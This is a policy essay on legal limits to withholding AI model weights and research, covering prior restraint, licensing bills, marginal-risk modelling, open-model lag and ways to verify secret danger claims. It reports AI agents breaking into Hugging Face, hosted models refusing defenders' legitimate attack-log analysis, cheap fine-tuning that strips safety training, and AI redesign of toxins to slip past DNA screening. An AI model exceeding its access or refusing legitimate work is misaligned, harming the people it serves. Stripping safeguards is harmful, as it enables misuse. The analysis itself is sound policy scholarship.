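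Most AI papers would be hard to stop under this test. Suppose a university team discovers a way to train a model for a tenth of the usual cost. The harm from publishing it would be indirect, because someone else would have to use the method to build a model and then misuse it. It would not be immediate, because training takes time. It might be irreparable, since nobody can unpublish a paper, but that is true of any published idea. The case for stopping publication of a troop ship's sailing date is much stronger, because an enemy submarine needs only the date to plan an attack.

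Publishing weights comes closer to meeting the test. If a model can already break into hospital networks, a criminal who downloads it could use it for that the same day, and the developer could not recall it. The government would still have to show that the model had this ability and that its release would add to what attackers could already do. Judge Warren thought the government would probably meet the test in the *Progressive* case, but he had expert affidavits about a weapon whose effects were well known.

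In September 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to that of nuclear weapons. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which strengthens the evidence that AI is dangerous but shows little about whether publishing a paper is dangerous.

Congress could instead make publication a crime punishable after the fact, which would avoid the rule against prior restraint. Prosecutors rarely use this power for nuclear secrets, partly because a trial can reveal more than the leak did. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008, had given an Israeli agent roughly 150 documents, some of which contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged him under espionage law rather than the Atomic Energy Act. The threat of prison would still discourage many researchers from publishing, but it would not stop someone willing to take the risk.

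### What a licensing system would need

A licensing system is easier to defend than a ban because the developer may get permission. Courts still treat it as a kind of prior restraint if it applies to speech, since an official could refuse a licence to someone the government dislikes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, and in later cases, the Supreme Court required several safeguards:

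1. The law must give officials clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
2. Officials must decide promptly.
3. The applicant must be able to go to court.
4. The government must prove that a refusal is justified.

Born secrecy meets almost none of these requirements. The Energy Department does not have to decide promptly, "undue risk" is not a clear standard, and outsiders cannot formally challenge a classification. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic also lacked a clear standard, although the government acted promptly. If a court treated supplying weights as speech, officials would have to design a system very different from both.

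The requirement to decide promptly could conflict with ordinary rulemaking procedure. Before an agency issues a significant rule, the White House budget office may take 90 days to review a draft. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may take another 90 days to review the final text. Mark and Scher worry that the agency's rules would be out of date by then, and they want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this process.

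That would solve one problem but worsen another, because public comment lets outsiders point out that a threshold is vague or happens to fit only one company. Freedman's safeguard also concerns how quickly officials decide individual cases, not how quickly they write general rules. Congress could let the agency update technical thresholds quickly but keep full public comment for the basic standard, which should change less often.

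Officials don't have to provide these safeguards if a rule is "content-neutral", meaning that it doesn't depend on what somebody wants to say, such as a city's rule that every large event in a park needs a permit. A content-neutral rule must still be substantially related to an important government interest. A rule that depends on content faces strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to.

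A court could treat a safety test for models as a regulation of conduct or of content. A rule that stops a model from attacking networks on its own looks like a rule about conduct, but one that stops it from explaining how to grow a pathogen depends on the content of the answer. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to prepare for strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups peaceful ways to settle disputes. The government did not have to prove that a particular attack was coming, and Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support limits on publishing a dangerous model.

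The comparison is imperfect because the charity wanted to work directly with named groups, while a developer that posts weights on a public website is not working with anyone. The Court also stressed that people remained free to speak independently in those groups' favour. The government can cite the case to support acting on future harm, but the case doesn't settle whether officials can stop someone from publishing to the world.

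Licensing may also be unfair to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model before learning that it cannot release it. Mark and Scher recommend that the law say exactly what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A review before the most expensive training would give the company some warning, but officials would be judging a model that did not yet exist.

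### Is a file of weights speech?

All of this depends on whether the First Amendment applies to the material. The amendment clearly protects a research paper. The leading case on code is Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules of the 1990s. The State Department treated his program, Snuffle, as a weapon and required him to get a licence to export it. He argued that the rule stopped him from teaching his method, presenting it at conferences or publishing it.

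A federal district court agreed with Daniel Bernstein in 1996 that his source code was speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel also sided with him, because programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas. The panel did not extend speech protection to the object code that computers run. The case ended without a Supreme Court ruling, and no court has to follow the panel's decision.

Since then courts have often accepted that code can express ideas but upheld limits on what it does. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but that judges should consider its function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In 2008 an Arizona court let a prosecution proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech. A developer who relied on *Bernstein* alone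 would take a considerable risk.

Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code. Engineers read and discuss training algorithms, but they don't use the billions of numbers in a model's weights to explain ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine.

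Other lawyers see a stronger claim to protection. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and should themselves count as "pure speech". It accepts that this is contestable and that the government could still regulate AI systems. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, defends the outputs of AI systems as speech and warns against letting the government decide what they may say. Salib disagrees that outputs are speech, because he sees no protected speaker communicating through them. He would still give them the weaker protection courts give to tools that help people speak, such as loudspeakers.

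The comparison with object code seems right about the file but leaves out its users. A person who downloads a model to write a political pamphlet is using it to speak, and the First Amendment also protects people who want to listen or read. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court sided with an American who wanted to receive political material from abroad. A user could make a similar argument against a ban on Chinese open models. The argument would be stronger against a rule aimed at a model's political opinions than against one aimed at its ability to attack power stations.

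Vagle would build First Amendment protections into a licensing system regardless of how much the Amendment protects model weights. Mark and Scher expect weights to receive less protection, but they give legislators nearly the same advice, which is to assume a high level of protection so that the law survives a challenge.

This is good advice even if the courts eventually decide that weights are not speech. Clear standards make a rule less vague, and review by a judge makes it harder for an official to punish a critic. The burden of proof is the difficult part, because if the government has to prove the danger and the evidence is thin, the developer will win and the release will be permanent. *Freedman* partly addresses this by allowing a short, fixed delay while a court decides. Officials could hold back weights for a few weeks, but would then have to prove their case or let the developer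 publish.

### What current proposals would require

Members of Congress and one AI company have proposed four very different standards. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a general safety law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo independent audits. Within 180 days, a federal under secretary would have to propose or finalize rules on what a framework must contain and how the government licenses auditors (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

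The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest people could disagree completely about whether a model meets that standard, since they might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. The act defines catastrophic risk more exactly, as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. OpenAI's framework sets a far higher threshold for severe harm.

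The bill would also let officials issue emergency orders. According to PolicyRisk, wilfully violating an order could bring up to ten years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. These penalties could stop a company from hosting a model, but an order would do little about weights that others had already copied. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

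The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an imminent or catastrophic-risk event, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). A company cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so applied literally to open models, this requirement would prohibit publishing the weights of any model it covered. If Congress intends such a large restriction, it ought to state it explicitly.

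The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. For the systems the bill covers, whether to publish research would be mostly irrelevant, because nobody could lawfully build them.

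Of the proposals, Anthropic's would make it hardest for the government to block a model. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

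| Proposal | Who decides | Test | Consequence for open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, under federal rules and outside audits, with officials able to issue emergency orders | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | An emergency order could not recall copies | Introduced in July 2026, pending in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Congress sets the duty, and the developer must build the switch | The developer can stop the model in an imminent or catastrophic-risk event | Impossible to satisfy once others hold copies | Introduced by August 2026 |
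| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by listing what is forbidden | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | No lawful model to publish | Introduced in September 2026, not law |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, on the government's evidence | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court order would help only before release | Leaked in October 2026, under revision |

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a test that the government would rarely meet, particularly after Commerce shut down two of its models by letter in June. But the draft comes closest to what judges require for a prior restraint, because it puts the burden of proof on the government and lets a court decide. Under the draft, Commerce would have had to produce its evidence for the June shutdown.

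The draft's weakness is that it requires danger to be "imminent". That test is reasonable for a hosted model, because the government can wait until a danger is close and then have the model switched off. Published weights may become dangerous a year later, when somebody finds a better way to fine-tune them, and by then it is too late for a court to prevent their release. For an open-weight release, the judge would need to ask how dangerous the model could plausibly become while people still have copies. The developer would also have to give notice before publishing, so that the government could go to court in time.

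## Measuring whether withholding a model reduces harm

A laboratory, official or judge who stops a release ought to know how much harm that will prevent, which depends on what people could do without the release. A sound standard would start by trying to measure the release's marginal risk, which is the harm that the release itself adds.

### Compared with what?

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its new model would help a beginner make a biological weapon. It gives the model to a group of volunteers, and 35% of them complete a harmless version of one difficult step. In a similar group given a search engine, textbooks and the best model anyone can already download, 30% succeed, so the new model has added five percentage points. The model would have looked much more dangerous if the laboratory had compared it with no help at all.

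The right comparison depends on the user. A trained virologist might gain nothing from a model that helps a beginner a lot, and a rich criminal group could hire a virologist instead. The comparison also depends on whether the alternative will stay available. If it is a hosted model that its owner can switch off, publishing equally capable weights adds to the danger even without adding any new ability. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues argued that people should judge an open model against its substitutes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Kapoor and colleagues traced both the benefits and the harms of open models to two features: users can customise them, and nobody can easily monitor that use.

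Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument in June when it said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. That was a fairly good reason to leave one hosted model online alongside another, but it would have been a poor one for publishing Fable's weights.

### When publication helps attackers more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a publication is more useful to attackers or defenders. How much it helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A publication therefore helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, which the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". Published weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

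The same two factors apply to defenders, but defenders also need a solution. How much they benefit depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

These factors explain why security researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the vendor time to respond. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw even if researchers hadn't published it. After OpenAI held back GPT-2, several teams cited this practice to defend publishing similar language models.

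Shevlane and Dafoe warned that the comparison with software vulnerabilities might not hold. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Many misuses of AI are closer to that case because they exploit social habits. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection software gives only limited help. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles that got past a detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector was trained on many of them.

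Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out the scientific and economic benefits, which could still justify publishing.

The software comparison fits today's hacking models better than it fitted GPT-2, because today's models find ordinary flaws that programmers can fix. But a fix can also show an attacker where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive them. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can respond by shipping fixes faster, but a hospital with old equipment may not be able to install them any faster.

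### Who does withholding delay?

Withholding an AI model delays only people who have no other route to a similar one. A state agency might steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, or train its own model on a hosted model's answers. A small hospital will do none of these things, so the restriction may delay the hospital longer than the agency. Commey built part of this reasoning into a mathematical model in July 2026.

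After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. The incident shows that restrictions can obstruct defenders during an attack, though it is a single case and concerns overcautious safeguards more than withheld weights.

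Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model or admits selected users
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does
- open weights with safeguards, published immediately
- open weights with minimal restrictions, also published immediately

Three groups respond to these policies. Sophisticated adversaries can seek substitutes and strip safeguards from published weights. Opportunistic adversaries mostly act only when access is easy. Defenders are many separate organisations and software maintainers protecting different systems.

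Commey assumes that everyone gets access at once if the developer publishes the weights. If the developer withholds the model, members of each group find adequate substitutes at a constant yearly rate, so the chance that a member has one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*). The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

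| Group | Yearly rate | Chance of access after one year if withheld | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

Publication therefore helps opportunists most. It helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have had a substitute anyway.

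### How one assumption changes the answer

Suppose that access does as much good in the hands of defenders as it does harm in the hands of sophisticated adversaries. Counting only those two groups, publication has a benefit of 0.50 and a harm of 0.39. But opportunists gain almost 1. If they do just over a tenth as much harm as sophisticated adversaries would with the same access, the total harm exceeds the benefit and withholding is better. Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below a tenth.

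The result also changes if, at the baseline rates, the model is more than about 28% more useful for attack than for defence, because sophisticated adversaries then gain more than defenders.

Commey proves five general results, which show which quantities matter:

1. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding gives them more time with the technology, counting earlier years more heavily. At the baseline, adversaries get 73% of the value of immediate, permanent access and defenders get 67%.
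2. If a model is equally useful to both groups, publication adds more by any given date to the group that finds substitutes more slowly.
3. In a simplified version, if there is a point at which faster substitution by adversaries makes publication better than control, there is only one. There may be none, because enough casual misuse can make control better at every speed, and large enough benefits can make publication better even when adversaries are slow.
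4. When many independent defenders achieve more by working on a problem separately, that point usually comes sooner.
5. A defender-first window gives a real head start only if defenders install their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

The fifth result is the most practical. In the baseline case, defenders take about five months on average to deploy protections, and a one-year window has about a 70% chance of giving them a head start. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance falls to about 11%, even with an endless window. Commey sensibly recommends tying such windows to milestones, such as tested patches, instead of fixed dates.

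For the full comparison, Commey scores each policy as its benefits minus its harms, in arbitrary units. The harms include a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. He then repeats the comparison with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
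| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best window at the baseline is 1.72 years, but Commey capped it at two and warns against reading the result as a recommendation. If casual misuse is about a third of its baseline level, the best choice in most cases is to publish immediately with safeguards. Commey's formulas favour controlled access if the one-time figure for irreversible losses is a little over three times its baseline value and nothing else changes. That figure partly reflects rare disasters, and an estimate of those could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

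The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The calculation also treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, but in practice, when a Chinese laboratory publishes a strong model, every group can get it on the same day.

The model is therefore useless for deciding whether to release a particular AI system until someone measures the inputs, but it is more useful for checking arguments. A developer who says that withholding "buys time" should be able to say who gains time, who loses it, and what defenders will do with it.

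### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models is the best-measured input to estimates of whether withholding a model reduces harm. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, 93 days behind on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

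How far open models lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private figure is probably a better guide to the gap in practice.

Government testers have looked most closely at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten in most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 the same month and reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6,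 released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, though on a different set of tests.

AI models' hacking ability can improve greatly within a few months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, never broke in.

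The two institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights in July. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test built from 41 browser flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

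But Kimi K3, an open-weight model, finished all 32 steps of the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, a few months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is a warning mainly for small, badly protected organisations.

These lags change the earlier calculation substantially. Suppose a comparable open model appears an average of six months after a closed one, and opportunists can use it. Their rate of substitution is then about two a year instead of almost zero. Publication would add 0.61 to their chance of access three months after the decision, but only 0.14 after a year, when 86% of them would have a substitute even if the first developer withheld its model. Withholding a model like this would only delay access, giving defenders months to prepare.

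The lag is only a rough substitute for the rates Commey needs, because some people who can download a model cannot run it. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured, including how long defenders take to turn access into working protection and how much harm comes from attackers who could not act without a public release.

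### What it costs to remove safeguards

Removing a model's safeguards costs very little. *The Open Weight Paradox*, the essay that criticised access restrictions, cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so closed models are also vulnerable when their owners sell fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites another team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200. Both models are old and the newest ones are larger, but AISI also found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough to remove safeguards.

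Sometimes an open model has hardly any safeguards to remove. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but complied when the testers asked again. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, so attackers who choose a weaker open model can afford many more attempts.

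Commey still considers removable safeguards useful because they may deter casual users who would not bother to remove them. His baseline assumes that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. That seems optimistic for a popular model, since one person can remove the safeguards and post the altered copy for everyone else. He also counts the safeguards' interference with legitimate security work as a drawback.

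### The case for the marginal-risk test

The test's main advantage is preventing pointless secrecy. If attackers already have an equivalent model on their own machines, withholding another one deprives defenders of a tool without taking anything away from the attackers. Commey concludes that control is then justified only if it prevents enough misuse by other people, or enough irreversible loss, to make up for what defenders give up.

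The test also makes it harder to use safety as a pretext. A company has to show that the frightening thing its model can do wasn't already possible with a model from somewhere else. Under this test, the Energy Department would have struggled to justify classifying the Argonne physicists' list of published sources.

### Many small steps

The test's greatest weakness is that small increases in danger add up. OpenAI guarded against this by comparing gpt-oss with o3 as well as with other open models. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each publish a model that raises attackers' success rate by a tenth over the best model already available. Each can honestly say that it has added little, because its model is compared only with the one before it. After ten releases, the success rate is about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

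Researchers often say that somebody else will soon publish the same result, or that their own paper adds little to what is known. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both excuses and propose that researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

That is the right question for a government or professional body that sets rules for everybody. It helps a single laboratory less when a foreign competitor will publish next month anyway. The laboratory could follow the rule it wishes everyone followed and prevent almost no harm. But if every laboratory reasons this way, one of them will publish because they all expected another to.

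A regulator could compare each new model both with what is available now and with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI did. If the model adds little to what is available now, but the total danger has risen a lot since the baseline, the regulator has a reason to set a limit for all developers, since blocking only one will do little good.

### Disasters too rare to count

Marginal risk is easiest to measure for harms that happen often. Banks and insurers have records of many cyberattacks, so they could notice if attacks became more common after a model's release, but nobody has comparable records for engineered pandemics.

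If releasing a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but if the added chance is one in a million, the toll is ten. No test of the model can show which chance is correct. Testers can show that a model helps volunteers with one step of making a pathogen, but they then have to guess how many people would try to make one, how many would complete the other steps, and whether anyone would stop them.

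Commey's model takes the harm from such disasters as an input, so it cannot be used to estimate that harm. Leaving the harm out would mean treating it as zero, which is surely wrong. But if analysts can pick any figure, their reasoning becomes as one-sided as Judge Warren's in the *Progressive* case. Reviewers can at least publish the figure they used and show how large it would have to be to change the decision.

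### What measurement cannot settle

Even perfect measurements would not show how much risk is acceptable. Two people could agree that publishing a model would prevent 200 serious attacks on hospitals a year and add a one in 100,000 chance of a pandemic, yet disagree about whether to publish it. One might favor publishing because the hospital attacks are nearly certain otherwise. The other might think that no company should impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

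Commey's discount rate is another judgment of this kind. At 35% a year, a harm two years from now counts about half as much as the same harm today, and one five years from now about a sixth. A company in a fast-moving market might reasonably plan with that rate, but it is harder to defend for published weights, which people can keep and improve for decades. Commey did not vary the rate in his simulations.

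Measurement also cannot settle who bears the burden of proof, which will decide many cases while so many of Commey's inputs remain unmeasured.

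## How outsiders can check a secret claim of danger

A laboratory whose model can break into power stations could prove it by publishing a working attack, but criminals could then use it. If the laboratory publishes nothing, outsiders have to take its word, and a laboratory with an ordinary model could make the same claim to keep its work from a rival.

When a laboratory says research is too dangerous to publish, it is making three claims: the research can cause a certain harm, people couldn't easily cause that harm already, and the danger is why the laboratory is withholding it. Usually only the first claim depends on secret evidence. Outsiders can check the second by testing models already in circulation, and they can learn a good deal about the third from dated records of the decision. So a laboratory that refuses to discuss any of the three is hiding more than it needs to.

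Somebody has to look at the secret evidence to check it, and each extra person who sees it could leak it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five people and about 40% with fifty. A good checking method therefore gives a trustworthy answer while showing the evidence to few people.

### The bird flu board

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, had to judge such a claim in autumn 2011. Ron Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* on the research that led to his dispute over a Dutch export licence, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted a similar paper to *Nature*. Each had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people.

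In December the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members later wrote that they had been unanimous. The authors then presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and revised their papers. The board met again in closed session on March 29 and 30, questioned both authors and received a classified briefing. It then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some revisions.

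The board said the new information had "changed the Board’s risk/benefit calculation", MDedge reported. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) set out the board's test, which was to publish unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a "significant and near‐term risk", or unless no benefit could justify the danger. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the papers could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States censored useful findings.

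The minority disagreed. Fouchier's altered viruses appeared to them to be as deadly as the original strain, so they considered his paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that the existing surveillance system could make much use of the mutations. All 18 voters had the same manuscript and could question its author, yet they disagreed about what he had made, so letting experts see secret evidence does not guarantee that they will agree on it.

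Michael Osterholm, a board member who also directed CIDRAP, wrote to officials afterwards to complain that they had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. The timing was also convenient, since the government had launched a new policy on reviewing risky research the day before the board announced its decision, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. But the board did publish its vote and the minority's reasons, which is more than any AI laboratory publishes about a disagreement inside its safety committee.

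The board could only advise, and the journals waited voluntarily. The board also got involved late, and it wrote that people should identify such problems early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) suggested having expert panels review AI papers and keeping a record of those rejected as too risky, including each paper's subfield and its authors' institution. The record is the better part of the proposal because readers could use it to check whether a panel was blocking mostly university papers while approving similar work from companies, without seeing any of the dangerous material.

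### A library with a guard

Both sides of the H5N1 vote agreed that scientists urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate use for them. Microsoft researchers helped build one after they discovered a weakness in the screening of synthetic DNA.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. Researchers found that AI design tools could rewrite a harmful protein, such as the poison ricin, so that the software no longer recognised it. They worked in confidence with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations to improve the software, and published in *Science* in October 2025, after the fixes were in wide use. The work was done only on computers, so it showed that the redesigned sequences could get past the screening, but not that the resulting proteins would be poisonous.

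The paper left out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds this material and decides who can have it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the procedure:

1. IBBIS keeps the material in tiers according to its potential hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the critical software.
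2. A researcher who wants access states their identity, affiliation and intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request and admits only legitimate scientists doing relevant research.
4. The researcher signs an agreement, which includes a promise not to disclose the data, and then receives it.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running. Microsoft says that, to its knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed such a system before.

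This scheme improves on publishing a paper with details removed, because a sceptical specialist can repeat the work. Its main weakness is that the gatekeeper, IBBIS, may not be fully independent. Microsoft pays for the scheme, and an IBBIS employee co-wrote the follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Readers must also ask IBBIS for that paper's withheld data. The paper tested whether screening software could catch redesigned sequences ordered in short pieces, and the results were mostly reassuring. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many researchers have asked IBBIS for access or how many it has refused, and without them outsiders can't tell whether its committee is careful, obstructive or inactive.

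Others are extending the approach. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, proposes access tiers for AI biology tools themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi note in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a flaw in one screening tool often affects the others, so one careless disclosure could expose many DNA companies. They describe a consortium, the SBRC, whose members have agreed on terms for sharing newly found flaws.

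Outsiders can sometimes use secret information without seeing it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a project called SecureDNA, which encrypts both a customer's DNA order and its own list of dangerous sequences, then compares the two in encrypted form. A DNA company can therefore screen its orders without learning what is on the list. But the company also cannot judge whether a sequence belongs on it, so somebody else has to check the list.

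### Government testers

Governments can check such claims themselves, and several laboratories now let them. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, which Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes as voluntary.

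Laboratories give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and it can test them in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By May it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. This arrangement is well suited to checking secret claims because officials with security clearances can compare a model's answers with facts that the laboratory isn't allowed to know.

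The public sees much less. CAISI has published detailed reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but both are Chinese models, so it had no American partner's secrets to protect. The UK's AI Security Institute has published results on American models, including GPT-6 Astra. Both institutes depend on laboratories for early access, so they have a reason not to embarrass those laboratories.

Neither institute can block a release by itself. The British one is not a regulator. CAISI's parent department does have that power, and its head signed the June letter to Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the renegotiated partnerships reflect directives from the commerce secretary. CAISI is therefore independent of the companies but not of the politicians who might want to punish or favour one of them. A second opinion from Britain helps with that, as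 long as American officials allow British testers to see the models.

A clean test result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Testers from both governments probed Fable 5 before its launch, but someone got past some of its safeguards soon afterwards.

### What three state laws let outsiders see

State laws make companies keep and publish records that outsiders can check. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It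 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 53 lets a developer black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, which could include models it never releases. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, though the law excuses statements made in good faith. This ban could in principle apply to a company that invented a danger to keep its research from competitors.

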